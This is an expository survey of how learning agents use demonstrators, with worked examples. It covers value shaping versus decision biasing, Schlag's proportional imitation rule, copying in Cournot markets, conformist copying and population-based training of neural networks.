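In decision biasing, seeing the demonstrator choose d raises the learner's probability of choosing d next:

π(d) ← π(d) + α_i · [1 − π(d)].

The rate α_i sets the strength of imitation. The values Q stay as they were, and after the next choice the influence is gone.

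In value shaping, the learner updates its value for d as if it had chosen d itself and received a reward of 1:

Q(d) ← Q(d) + α_i · [1 − Q(d)].

The third method infers what the demonstrator values. The learner stores these inferred values separately from its own, updates them with each observed choice, and lets them influence its decisions. This takes more memory and computation, but the separation allows the learner to ignore the demonstrator's preferences later.

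Suppose the learner values two arms at 0.6 and 0.4 and sees the demonstrator choose the second. With α_i = 0.2, value shaping raises the second arm's value to 0.4 + 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.52. If the demonstrator chooses it again, the value rises to 0.52 + 0.2 · 0.48 = 0.616, and the learner now prefers the second arm without ever having received a reward from it. The learner's own rewards can reverse this preference. If it tries the second arm and gets a reward of 0, then with α_p also at 0.2 the arm's value falls to about 0.49, and the learner prefers the first arm again.

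To compare this with decision biasing, let the learner choose each arm with probability proportional to exp(5 · Q). Its probability of choosing the second arm is then:

| | Decision biasing | Value shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| After one observation | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| After two in a row | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| One choice later | 0.27 | 0.52 |

(The last row leaves out anything learned from the choice in between.) The two methods look almost the same after one observation. But standard decision biasing starts again from the learner's own values each time, so a second observation adds nothing, and the effect disappears after one choice.

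Value shaping is therefore more useful with a good demonstrator and more harmful with a bad one. Ten observations in a row would raise the second arm's value from 0.4 to 0.94. Even a learner that keeps testing an arm will overvalue it while the demonstrations continue. Suppose an arm always gives a reward of 0, and the learner pulls it once for each demonstration it sees. With α_p = 0.2 and α_i = 0.1, the learner's estimate of the arm's value after each demonstration settles at about 0.36 instead of 0.

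Overvaluing an arm leads the learner to try it and discover the error, but the learner may never try an arm it undervalues. The version of value shaping that best fitted people's choices in Najar and colleagues' experiments can cause such undervaluing, because it also lowers the value of the option the demonstrator passed over, moving it towards −1. In the example, a single observation would then change the values from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.28 and 0.52.

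### Which route people use

Najar and colleagues ran two experiments, with 24 and 44 people, and reanalysed data from a third with 302. In the two new experiments, participants repeatedly chose between two symbols that won or lost a point. The better symbol won 70% of the time in the first experiment and 60% in the second. Participants also watched choices made by a computer, which they believed came from another participant earning points from the same symbols. A "skilled" demonstrator picked the better symbol 80% of the time and an "unskilled" one 20%.

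Earlier experiments strictly alternated one observation with one choice, which made it hard to tell a lasting influence from a brief one. In this experiment, participants sometimes saw several demonstrations or made several choices in a row.

When the demonstrator was skilled, value shaping best explained the behaviour of an estimated 90% of participants in the first experiment and nearly all in the second. A model that ignored demonstrations was usually the best explanation when the demonstrator was unskilled. Decision biasing also failed a more direct check. It predicts that people imitate less on their second choice after a demonstration than on their first, but the predicted drop did not match participants' behaviour. An improved version that let successive demonstrations add up failed in the same way.

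The third experiment used payoffs that drifted over time and the recorded choices of real players. Value shaping was again the best-supported model, though less decisively. It best explained the behaviour of about 53% of participants, compared with 25% if the four models had split them evenly.

In all three experiments, participants learned more from their own rewards than from the demonstrator's choices, even when the demonstrator chose correctly more often than they did. This could be a bias towards one's own experience, but it is also reasonable, because they never saw whether the demonstrator's choices were rewarded.

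People also imitated the skilled demonstrator more than the unskilled one, although nobody told them which was which. Najar and colleagues explain this with a rule that adjusts the imitation rate itself:

α_i ← α_i + α_m · (τ − α_i).

Here τ is 1 if the demonstrator chose the option the learner currently values most and 0 otherwise, and α_m sets how quickly the imitation rate changes. The rate starts at zero and rises each time the demonstrator agrees with the learner. With α_m = 0.1, two agreements raise it to 0.19 and a disagreement then lowers it to 0.17. Adding this rule improved the model's fit in both new experiments.

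The rule is easy to apply because it needs neither the demonstrator's rewards nor a model of its preferences, but it works only if the learner already knows something. A learner that wrongly prefers machine A will come to trust another player who makes the same mistake.

The gap in skill between demonstrators also has to be large for people to notice it. In the third experiment, the better demonstrator was right 84% of the time and the worse one about 60%. Participants adjusted their imitation only when the experimenters also told them the demonstrators' scores on an intelligence test.

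An unskilled demonstrator that picks the worse symbol 80% of the time is as informative as a skilled one, because a learner could do the opposite. Some participants may have done so. Allowing α_i to be negative made value shaping the best model for the unskilled demonstrator in the second experiment too.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond this task. *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making* (2023) points out that all the models researchers had fitted to interactive group experiments used decision biasing, and calls for more evidence on which process matters more. Najar and colleagues note that a single-step task cannot distinguish raising an action's value from adding a bonus to its reward or making a lasting change to the policy, because all three make the action more likely next time.

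*Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity* (2026) compares models of conformity by looking at more than people's choices. In one model, agreeing with others is a kind of reward. In another, only money is rewarding, but people copy observed decisions while pursuing it. Both predict that people will stay with an option others chose even after losing money on it. Only the first predicts that people will come to like unrelated cues that happen to appear when they agree with the majority.

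Imitation could change a learner's rewards as well as its values. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes "imitative incentive learning", in which an agent adopts the incentives that another individual seeks. Value shaping leaves the learner's rewards unchanged, so disappointing results can still correct it. A learner that has adopted someone else's incentives would judge its results by those incentives, so it could no longer learn from experience that copying was a mistake.

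### What lasts when the expert leaves

A learner that copies the right action in a bandit has little else to learn, but in a larger world it also needs to know what to do in places where it never saw the demonstrator. Keßler and colleagues used the simulated foragers introduced earlier to test how well decision biasing and value shaping prepare a learner for such places.

Each forager searched a walled grid of 10 by 10 cells, with four special cells worth 0, 25, 50 and 75. An episode ended when the forager found a reward or had taken 40 actions. The forager could watch an expert that had practised for 120 episodes during its first ten episodes, and it searched alone during its last ten.

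The decision-biasing learner mixed its own policy, weighted by 1 − ω, with a social policy, weighted by ω. The social policy always took the step that brought the learner closest to the expert. At the extreme, ω = 1, copying replaces the learner's own policy. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* models imitation this way, with agents that copy the action of another agent picked at random. The value-shaping learner instead added a fixed bonus to its value for each action it saw the expert take, in the state where the expert took it.

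Each method had a model-free and a model-based version. The model-free learner updated its values only from moves it made. The model-based learner also recorded where its actions led, and between moves it replayed remembered situations to update its values further. The comparison learners were model-free and model-based learners that could not see the expert.

While the expert was present, all four social learners earned more than either of the learners that could not see it. Value shaping did best and matched the expert's own performance, with or without a model. After the expert left:

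| | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Decision biasing | Collapsed, and did worse than learning alone | Kept improving and overtook value shaping |
| Value shaping | Stayed at about the same level | Stayed at about the same level |

According to the paper, the collapse probably happened because following the expert kept the learner on the expert's paths. Once it stopped following the expert, the model-free learner had poor value estimates everywhere else and no quick way to improve them. The model-based learner had followed similar paths, but it could then use its record of the grid to work out better values.

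That record also came to resemble the expert's, especially near rewards, because copying changed where the learner went and therefore what it found out for itself. No learner tried to infer what the expert knew.

In a second set of simulations, two of the rewards swapped places when the expert left. Value shaping now had a drawback, because its bonuses still favoured the cell that had been best. Performance fell at first for every learner except the model-free one that had learned alone, and all the model-based learners then recovered. In a third set, the learners began from new starting positions, and the performance of most social learners dipped only briefly. The performance of the model-free learner with decision biasing collapsed in both the second and third sets.

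The design of the simulations may exaggerate that collapse. The social learners' parameters, including the weight ω, were tuned to maximise reward over the ten episodes with the expert, which favours heavy reliance on it. When the learning rates were tuned as well, they repeatedly came out so low that the learners hardly learned for themselves and did badly once alone, so those rates were fixed at the values that suited solitary learners. The model-free follower also ignored walls when it judged its distance from the expert, whereas the model-based one took them into account, so the two differed in how well they could follow as well as in how they learned.

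In the simulations, the expert was also always competent and had the same rewards as the learner, and none of the learners inferred the expert's values. The results show that a learner can gain flexible knowledge from an expert without inferring the expert's values, but not how much better it might do if it did infer them.

### Weighing habit, results and intentions

So far each learner has had one way of using a demonstration. Lopes, Melo and colleagues (2009), in *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, built a model that combines several. It scores every available action in three ways:

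- Q_B is the agent's baseline preference, which favours actions that take less energy.
- Q_E is how well the action leads to the final state the demonstrator reached, whatever the route. This is emulation.
- Q_I is how well the action fits the intention the agent infers behind the demonstration. Lopes and colleagues call this imitation, because the inferred intention may include performing a particular action.

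The agent takes the action with the highest total,

Q = w_B · Q_B + w_E · Q_E + w_I · Q_I,

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. The weight w_I does the job of an imitation weight, but it multiplies a score for each action instead of penalising distance from a policy.

The model infers the intention by computing how likely the demonstrated actions would be under each possible goal and selecting the goal that makes them most likely. The inference therefore depends on what else the demonstrator could have done. Suppose actions A and B both lead to the same result, the agent finds B easier, and the demonstrator chose A. Then Q_B is 0 for A and 1 for B, and Q_E is 1 for both. Q_I is 1 for A and 0 for B, because a demonstrator that wanted only the result could just as well have used B. The total is w_E + w_I for A and w_E + w_B for B, so the agent copies A whenever w_I is larger than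 w_B. If A produces the result only nine times in ten, w_I must exceed w_B + 0.1 · w_E.

Lopes and colleagues used the model to reproduce well-known experiments with children and chimpanzees. In one, infants watched an adult switch on a light by touching a panel with her forehead. When the adult's hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their own foreheads, compared with 21% when she was holding a blanket around herself. The model gives the same pattern for any w_I above zero. An adult with free hands chose the forehead over an easier option, so using it was probably part of what she intended, whereas an adult with occupied hands had no choice.

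In another experiment, a demonstrator poked a stick into the top of a box, which did nothing, and then into the front, which released a reward. When the box was transparent, chimpanzees mostly skipped the useless step, but three- and four-year-old children copied it. The model reproduces this difference if children have a higher w_I. With an opaque box, the simulated agent copies both steps at any weighting because it knows of no other way to reach the reward, so faithful copying does not necessarily show a wish to imitate.

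The model can also produce behaviour that looks like emulation when w_E is zero. When w_I is near zero, the agent does nothing, because that takes the least energy. As w_I rises, it switches the light on by hand, and it uses its forehead only at higher values. An observer who saw it use its hand might conclude that its goal was to turn on the light, when the action came from a weak tendency to imitate.

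Lopes and colleagues propose no method for choosing the model's weights and say only that they depend on the individual's social, environmental and internal context. Giving children a higher w_I than chimpanzees describes how the two differ but doesn't explain why. The designer of an artificial agent would have to set the weights or find a rule for changing them.

### Do higher stakes favour emulation?

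Working out what a demonstrator wants takes more thought than repeating its last action, so an agent might make the effort only when the expected benefit justifies it. People seem to do something similar when they learn alone, planning more carefully in tasks where planning improves their results and the rewards are larger.

*No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies* (Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, 2025) looked for the same pattern in social learning. It analysed data from 226 people playing a fishing game with three boats and three kinds of fish. Participants knew which fish each boat tended to catch, but not which kind was currently worth points, which changed every six or seven rounds. They had to learn this by watching a demonstrator that always knew the valuable kind and chose the better of the two boats on offer. In half of the blocks, a valuable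 fish was worth ten times as much as in the other half.

Each block began with a sequence designed to separate imitation from emulation. For example, boat 1 might catch the valuable fish 80% of the time, boat 2 20% of the time and boat 3 never. The participant sees the demonstrator choose boat 2 over boat 3, then boat 1 over boat 3, then boat 2 over boat 3 again, and must then choose between boats 1 and 2. An imitator takes boat 2, which the demonstrator chose more often and most recently. An emulator works out which fish the demonstrator wants and takes boat 1.

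Participants made the choice an emulator would make 62% of the time, and the stakes had no detectable effect. The model that best fitted all their choices mixed emulation with repeating the demonstrator's last choice. When the mixture was allowed to vary with the stakes, emulation had a weight of 0.64 at low stakes and 0.63 at high stakes.

This does not rule out a cost-benefit rule in general. Levy and colleagues had used simulations to choose a rate of change at which emulation worked clearly better than imitation, so participants had a reason to use it. But emulation may have been so easy that avoiding it saved no effort, since participants already knew what each boat caught and only had to work out which of three fish was valuable. They suggest repeating the study with goals that are harder to infer or a world that is harder to plan in.

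Charpentier and colleagues proposed that the balance between emulation and imitation depends on reliability. In their account, people emulate when they can find a goal that explains the demonstrator's choices well, and imitate when they cannot. Price and Boutilier's confidence test is also unaffected by the stakes. If every reward becomes ten times larger, the learner's estimates and their uncertainties grow tenfold too, so the comparison between its own experience and the demonstrator's does not change.

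## Whom should an agent copy when it can see others' rewards?

In payoff-guided copying, a learner uses its peers' rewards to decide whom to copy. A peer's latest reward reflects luck as well as judgement, and when agents compete, it may also reflect harm done to rivals. How much the learner gains therefore depends on how strongly it responds to a peer's higher reward and on which peers it compares itself with.

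### Why copying whoever did better can fail

In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, the economist Karl Schlag (1996) looked for the best way to copy others with very little information. In his model, every agent in a population plays the same bandit. After each round, an agent sees the action and payoff of one other agent and then chooses again. It remembers nothing from earlier rounds, so it cannot build up value estimates. It knows only that payoffs lie between a minimum L and a maximum H.

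If agents copy anyone who earned more than they did, a worse option can spread. Suppose arm A always pays 0.5, while arm B pays 0.6 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. B averages only 0.42, but it pays more than A seven times in ten. An A-user that sees a B-user therefore switches with probability 0.7, while a B-user that sees an A-user switches with probability 0.3. If a large population starts evenly split and each agent observes another at random each round, B's share reaches 60% after one round and 99% after ten. The average payoff falls from 0.46 to almost 0.42.

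The rule fails because it ignores how much the payoffs differ. B's payoff is usually slightly higher but sometimes much lower. Schlag shows that the rule works if luck affects every arm in the same way, so that the arms differ only in their average payoffs, but that it does not distinguish a lucky payoff from a certain one.

Schlag's remedy is the proportional imitation rule. An agent that earned x and sees another earn y copies it with probability

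(y − x) / (H − L)

if y is higher than x, and otherwise keeps its own action. With L = 0 and H = 1, an A-user now copies a lucky B-user only one time in ten, whereas a B-user that earned nothing copies an A-user half the time:

| | A-user switches to B | B-user switches to A | Net movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy if better | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 towards B |
| Proportional imitation | 0.7 · 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.08 towards A |

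The net movement of 0.08 equals the difference between the two averages, 0.50 and 0.42. This relationship holds for any pair of arms, up to the scaling factor H − L. When two agents see each other, the probability that the first switches minus the probability that the second switches is always (y − x)/(H − L), whichever of them earned more. Averaged over many encounters, this becomes the difference in average payoffs divided by H − L, so the population moves toward the arm with the higher average even though no agent calculates an average.

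Schlag also proved that nothing else works. Call a rule "improving" if it never lowers the population's expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the arms pay and however many agents use each. A rule is improving only if it meets two conditions:

- An agent never switches to an action it has not just seen, because that action might be the worst available.
- For any two actions, the difference between the two switching probabilities is σ · (y − x), where σ is a constant between 0 and 1/(H − L).

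The largest σ gives the fastest improvement. Several rules reach this maximum, but among them only proportional imitation never copies an agent with a lower payoff. It also involves the least switching.

One of the other rules ignores the peer's payoff. The agent copies the action it sees with probability (H − x)/(H − L), so it copies more readily when its own payoff x was low. In the example, A-users who see B switch 50% of the time and B-users who see A switch 58% of the time, which again gives a net movement of 0.08 towards A. Agents can therefore achieve the same expected gain without seeing others' rewards, but they switch far more often and the average payoff fluctuates more.

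Proportional imitation is slow: from an even split, A needs about 56 rounds to reach 99%. The rule also needs a known limit on payoffs. If H is set much higher than any payoff that occurs, agents rarely switch. If payoffs have no limit, no rule can guarantee an improvement.

An agent that learns from its own rewards can also be misled by luck, and it solves this by remembering past rewards. It would need about 47 pulls of B before the gap of 0.08 between the arms was twice the standard error of its estimate. Schlag's agents forget every payoff, but earlier rounds still affect what share of the population uses each arm. An agent with memory can add a peer's reward to its own record of the arm the peer pulled, as the winner of the 2010 tournament did, instead of only using it to decide whether to copy on the spot.

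### From one copier to a population

If everyone in a large population uses proportional imitation and observes others at random, the share p of agents using an action changes by a simple formula:

p(next round) = p + p · (π − π̄) / (H − L),

where π is the action's average payoff and π̄ is the average over the whole population. In the example, A's share goes from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 · (0.50 − 0.46) = 0.52. This is a version of the replicator dynamic, which biologists devised to describe how natural selection changes the mix of strategies in a population. An action spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average, whether its users have more offspring or more imitators.

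Under this formula, copying cannot introduce new actions. An action whose share is zero stays at zero, so the population can find only the best of the actions it started with.

Watching more peers makes agents that copy the highest earner more easily misled by luck. Suppose each agent sees two others and copies the highest earner of the three. From an even split, B's share rises to 73% in one round, compared with 60% when each agent sees only one other, because an agent that sees more B-users is more likely to see one who was lucky.

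For this case, Schlag (1996), in *Which one should I imitate?*, recommends an adjusted form of proportional imitation. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an agent that earned x and sees peers earn y and z copies the first peer with probability

½ · (2 − z) · (y − x),

provided y is higher than x, and treats the second peer in the same way. An agent that earned 0.2 and sees payoffs of 0.8 and 0.6 copies the better peer with probability 0.42 and the second-best with probability 0.24, and it stays put with probability 0.34. The published version, Schlag (1999), in *Which One Should I Imitate?*, states the general point: an agent must sometimes copy the second most successful peer, though less often than the most successful. A rule that always follows the top earner reacts to the order of the payoffs and loses the information in their size.

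Seeing a second peer speeds up improvement. In the example, the population moves towards A about 1.5 times as fast as when each agent sees only one. But no rule for two peers is best in every situation, the way proportional imitation is for one peer.

### When success comes at a rival's expense

When one agent's choice affects another's payoff, as in a market but not in a bandit problem, the most successful agent may be a poor one to copy, even when luck plays no part.

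Suppose two firms sell the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both produce 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Neither can earn more by changing its output alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. Now one firm tries 5:

| Outputs | Price | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 and 4 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 5 and 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
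| 6 and 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A firm that learns from its own profit sees it fall from 16 to 15 and returns to an output of 4. If the firms instead copy the higher earner, the one still producing 4 sees that producing 5 earned more, so it raises its output to 5 and both firms' profits end up at 10. The same thing happens at an output of 6. Both firms sell at the same price, so the one that sells more earns more as long as the price is above zero.

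Copying also keeps both firms at an output of 6. If one firm cuts its output to 3, its profit rises from 0 to 9, but its rival's rises to 18. The first firm then copies its rival and returns to 6.

*The evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) established the general result for markets of this kind, known as Cournot competition. As *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) explains it, firms copy whichever output earned the most in the previous round and occasionally make mistakes. In the long run they settle at the Walrasian outcome, where each firm behaves as if its own output did not affect the price. This is good for customers and bad for the firms. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extends the result to other games, including ones in which agents draw on a shared resource. In those games, the extra competition benefits nobody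 outside the group.

The firms would do better to copy firms in other markets. Suppose many separate pairs of firms all produce 4, and one firm tries 5. A firm in another pair compares that firm's profit of 15 with its own 16 and does not follow. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003), in *Imitation*, show that whom agents copy matters more than the exact rule they use, which explains why Schlag's rule and Vega-Redondo's appear to lead to different outcomes in markets. Agents that copy their direct opponents reach the competitive outcome, while agents that copy others in the same position but with different opponents reach the Nash equilibrium.

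Apesteguia and colleagues tested this with 162 people over 60 rounds. Participants played in groups of three that changed every round, and chose among five outputs from 20 to 40 without knowing how the payoffs worked. The Nash output was 30 and the competitive output 40. The experimenters also simulated agents that copied the best performer they could see but chose at random one time in five.

| What participants could see | People's average output | Simulated agents |
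|---|---|---|
| Peers in the same role in other groups | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| Both | 31.7 | 33.6 |
| Direct opponents | 33.0 | 37.7 |

People moved in the predicted direction, but those who saw their opponents moved less far than predicted. Many relied on their own past payoffs or chose at random. When they switched actions, they were more likely to choose the most successful one they had seen if it had earned much more than their own, as Schlag's rule implies. They also copied direct opponents more than peers in other groups, although an opponent's success was a worse guide to what would raise their own payoff.

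Vega-Redondo's prediction depends on all firms having the same costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) prove in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that it fails with even the slightest difference in costs, because the market then spends some of its time at every outcome in which all firms choose the same output. In their experiments, however, the competitive outcome still predicted people's behavior well.

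Ding and colleagues study firms that can also change how they learn. A firm either copies the most profitable output or plays a best response, the output that would have earned it the most against its rivals' last choices. From time to time it compares the average past profits of the two rules and may adopt the more profitable one. The market can settle either with every firm copying at the competitive output or with every firm best-responding at the Nash output, even though copiers earn more when both kinds of firm share a market.

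The two-firm example suggests why. After both firms have produced 6 for a long time, a copier's average profit is close to 0. If its rival switches to the best response, producing 3 and earning 9, the copier earns 18 in that round, but its average over the whole period is still below 9. Best response now has the better record, so the copier may adopt it. Judging rules by their long-run profits can therefore help firms escape the zero-profit outcome they reached by copying whichever output earned more in the last round.

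### Copy the successful or copy the majority?

Copying the single highest earner is especially risky in a large group. In the earlier example with arms A and B, the top earner is a B-user unless every B-user was unlucky, which happens about six times in a million when there are ten of them. An agent could instead ignore rewards and copy the most common action, which is called conformist copying.

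Yaman, Bredeche and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *Meta-control of social learning strategies*. They simulated evolving populations of social learners and individual learners, in which the individual learners explored at random 10% of the time. The agents chose between two arms with bell-shaped reward distributions, and the arms swapped rewards halfway through the simulation.

When the two arms' reward distributions overlapped little, agents that copied the top earner adapted fastest to the swap, but agents that copied the majority did equally well by the end. When the distributions overlapped a lot, copying the top earner still did better soon after the swap, but copying the majority did better in the end. Just after a swap, most agents are still using the old arm, so copying the majority works poorly. Once enough agents have found the better arm, those that copy the majority are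 no longer misled by an occasional lucky reward from the worse one.

The advantage of conformist copying closely followed the probability that the highest reward in the group came from the worse arm (the correlation was 0.98). This probability rises when the worse arm's rewards vary more, and also when few agents are using the better arm. Yaman and colleagues therefore proposed that agents switch between strategies. An agent learns individually at first and after any sudden change in rewards. Otherwise, it follows this table:

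| | Most agents use the arm with the highest average reward | Most agents use another arm |
|---|---|---|
| Top earner probably used the better arm | Copy the majority | Copy the top earner |
| Top earner may well have been lucky | Copy the majority | Learn individually |

This rule tied for the best combination of high reward and little exploration in the main tests. A genetic algorithm, which improves rules by repeated selection and random variation, searched 6,561 possible rules and found the same one.

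The rule performed badly when rewards changed gradually. No single step was large enough to count as a change, so agents kept copying one another and stopped exploring. A neural network that chose among the same three strategies without a separate test for change performed much better. The rule's performance also recovered when the agents using it shared a population with other kinds of agent, because those other agents kept exploring.

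The rule's success is less impressive because of the information it requires. To check whether the majority is right, an agent must know each arm's average reward across the population, and with that knowledge it could just choose the arm with the highest average. The comparison between copying the top earner and copying the majority is more useful for agents that see only the top earner or only the majority.

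### Copying whole networks

Population-based training, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, applies payoff-guided copying to the weights of neural networks. Each network also has its own hyperparameters, which are settings it does not learn, such as the size of each learning step. Most of the time, the networks learn from their own rewards. At intervals, a network that is doing badly replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better one, randomly adjusts the copied hyperparameters, and resumes learning.

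*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* tried two ways of deciding when to copy. In the first, a network in the bottom 20% copies a random member of the top 20%. In the second, a network compares its average reward over the last ten episodes with that of a random peer, and copies the peer only if the peer's average is higher and the difference is statistically significant. The second method deals with luck by requiring more evidence before copying, whereas Schlag's rule makes copying less likely when the difference is small.

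Population-based training raised the best agent's average score from 93% to 106% of human performance on a set of 3D tasks, and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, compared with training the same number of networks separately with random hyperparameters. Part of the gain came from copying agents that happened to explore well. Unlike a lucky slot machine payout, lucky exploration teaches an agent something useful, which others gain by copying its weights.

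Researchers later used population-based training for agents that reached human level in the video game Quake III and grandmaster level in StarCraft II. But the method is greedy, a weakness the original paper noted, because it selects whatever does best now. With populations of ten or fewer, results were less reliable and sometimes poor. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) observes that good hand-made schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training, and that population-based training ends up performing worse than these schedules. Lowering the learning rate tends to improve performance quickly, so networks whose rate is lowered early get copied, even if they would have learned more with a later reduction.

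Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, measured the harm from this greed with 32 agents learning to control simulated bodies. After 50 million steps, agents that copied every million steps roughly matched or beat agents that never copied on most of five tasks. After a billion steps, the agents that copied were behind on four of the five. On a walking task, their score rose only from 3,822 to 3,870 points between 50 million and a billion steps, while the score of the agents that never copied rose from 3,309 to 7,005.

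Poor hyperparameters were only part of the cause. Even when every agent kept the same fixed hyperparameters and copied only weights, frequent copying could do worse than none, because the population filled up with near-identical agents. To address this, Doulazmi and colleagues divided the agents into four groups that copied every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. A struggling agent could also copy from another group. It took both weights and hyperparameters from a group that copied less often than its own, but only weights from one that copied more often, since that group's hyperparameters might be good only in the short run. This version scored highest on all five tasks, with 9,545 points on the walking task.

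*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language models that learn from automatically checked answers. Test scores for these models are noisy, so a model copies another only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best model by more than a set amount. If it trails by less, it keeps its weights and only changes its hyperparameters. Models are compared after equal computing time, so that a model does not look better merely because it has trained longer.

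On a set of logic puzzles, Xu and colleagues compared eight models that trained independently with eight that could copy one another:

| Starting hyperparameters | Independent | Copying only | Copying and changing hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned, average model | 75.4% | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| Well tuned, best model | 78.0% | 77.8% | 78.1% |
| Poor, average model | 40.9% | 70.1% | 76.4% |
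| Poor, best model | 45.9% | 70.5% | 76.7% |

(The best model is the one that scored highest on separate validation puzzles.)

With poor starting hyperparameters, the independent models improved at first, then got much worse. Copying alone prevented most of that decline, because a failing model could restart from one that was still improving. With well-tuned hyperparameters, copying mainly helped the weaker models catch up. An engineer keeping only the best of the eight models would have gained almost nothing from copying on these puzzles, though the average gain was larger on the other three benchmarks.

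## Whom should an agent copy when rewards are hidden or goals differ?

Payoff-guided copying does not work when rewards are hidden or goals differ, and a demonstrator's skill alone is then a poor guide to whom to copy. Suppose three arms are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the learner. A flawless agent with different goals always pulls the third arm, so copying it earns the learner nothing, while choosing at random earns 0.5 a pull on average. A mediocre agent with the learner's goals pulls the best arm half the time and a random arm otherwise, so copying it earns 0.75 a pull on average.

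Taylor-Davies and Lucas (2023) simulated this trade-off in *Balancing utility and cognitive cost in social representation*. Their learner copied a demonstrator's path through a small world with two destinations, but its own preferences determined its reward. The reward rose as the two agents' preferences became more alike and fell as the demonstrator's choices became noisier.

Shared abilities matter too, but earlier examples showed that a learner can emulate a demonstrator even when it cannot reproduce the demonstrator's movements. A demonstrator that pursues the wrong results is less useful to copy, even if the learner could match its movements well.

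### Trusting the average choice

The simplest approach is to assume that other agents, taken together, tend to choose well for the learner. Lupu, Durand and Precup (2018), in *Leveraging Observational Learning for Exploration in Bandits*, built this assumption into the upper confidence bound method (UCB), a standard bandit method that adds a bonus to arms the learner has seldom tried. Their version, Target-UCB, pulls the arm with the highest value of

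m_a + √(C · ln t / N_a) · √(max(Ñ_a − N_a, 0) / Ñ_a).

Here m_a is the learner's average reward from arm a, N_a is how many times the learner has pulled it, Ñ_a is how many times the observed "target" has pulled it, t is the round and C is a constant. The first square root is the usual bonus for uncertainty. The second reduces that bonus as the learner's pulls catch up with the target's.

Suppose C is 2 and the learner has pulled an arm ten times in 100 rounds. The usual bonus would be 0.96. It falls to 0.90 if the target has pulled the arm 90 times, and to zero if the target has pulled it only ten times. The learner therefore explores the arms that the target favours, and its own rewards determine whether it stays with them.

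In one test, two arms gave average rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. Target-UCB still learned from a target that seldom chose the better arm, but a learner that always copied the target's favourite arm did not. The target can also be the average of several agents' choices. A group of 20 agents that used Target-UCB and watched their neighbours in a network had much lower regret than a single agent using UCB.

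Lupu, Durand and Precup (2019), in *Leveraging Observations in Bandits*, proved that the learner's total regret grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds, even with a very poor target. But according to the 2018 paper, a bad target can leave the learner with more regret than plain UCB, and the method cannot detect when this is happening. That paper's proof assumes that the target pulls the best arm a minimum number of times that grows with the number of rounds. If the target never pulls that arm, the learner has no bonus for it, and one unlucky reward at the start can make the learner stop choosing it permanently.

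Averaging also hides differences in goals. If one observed agent shares the learner's goals and four others all prefer a different arm, the average points to the wrong arm.

### Comparing others with the learner's own experience

In Mirzaei and colleagues' free-energy method, the learner sees every agent's actions but only its own rewards. It judges each agent by how well that agent's choices fit what the learner has found out for itself. The method does not assume that the other agents are competent or share the learner's goals.

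The learner first computes its own reference policy by Thompson sampling. For each arm, it keeps a probability distribution over the arm's average reward, which narrows as the learner gains experience. It repeatedly draws one value from each distribution and records which arm has the highest value. The share of rounds in which an arm has the highest value is the learner's probability that this arm is the best. These shares make up the policy π_TS.

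Next, it estimates each other agent's policy. It keeps a score N(a) for every arm and updates the scores after each observed choice:

N(a) ← (1 − λ) · N(a) + λ · e(a),

where e(a) is 1 for the chosen arm and 0 for the rest, and λ is a step size (not an imitation weight). Dividing the scores by their sum gives the estimated policy π̂_i for agent i. Mirzaei and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so a choice made seven rounds ago counts about half as much as the latest one. This lets the estimate follow agents that are still learning. They also mix in 15% of a uniform policy, so an agent that always pulls the first of three arms ends up with an estimate of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05).

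The learner then looks for a policy π that makes the following quantity, the free energy, as low as possible:

F(i, π) = c · KL(π‖π_TS) + H(π) + KL(π‖π̂_i).

The first term penalises distance from the learner's reference policy, and the last penalises distance from agent i. H(π) is the entropy, a measure of the policy's randomness. Mirzaei and colleagues include it because the best policy in a bandit always pulls the same arm, which gives an entropy of zero. The constant c, which they set to 0.5, controls how much the learner's own experience counts.

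The solution is

π̃_i(a) = π_TS(a) · π̂_i(a)^(1/c) / Z_i,

where Z_i is the sum of π_TS(a) · π̂_i(a)^(1/c) over all arms. It has the same form as the solution for an anchor policy in the first section. Here, though, the learner's own policy is the anchor, and the logarithm of the other agent's probability takes the place of the reward.

The minimum free energy for agent i is −c · log Z_i, so the agent with the highest Z_i has the lowest free energy. The learner also calculates its own free energy, using π_TS in place of π̂_i. If its own is lowest, it acts on π_TS. Otherwise, it acts on π̃_i for the agent with the lowest free energy.

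Suppose the learner's reference policy over three arms is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2):

| Agent | Estimated policy | Z | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pulls arm 1 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.406 | 0.45 |
| Always pulls arm 3 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.164 | 0.90 |
| The learner itself | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.92 |
| Picks at random | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.111 | 1.10 |

The learner follows the first agent and pulls arm 1 more than 99% of the time. The random agent comes last because its choices carry no information.

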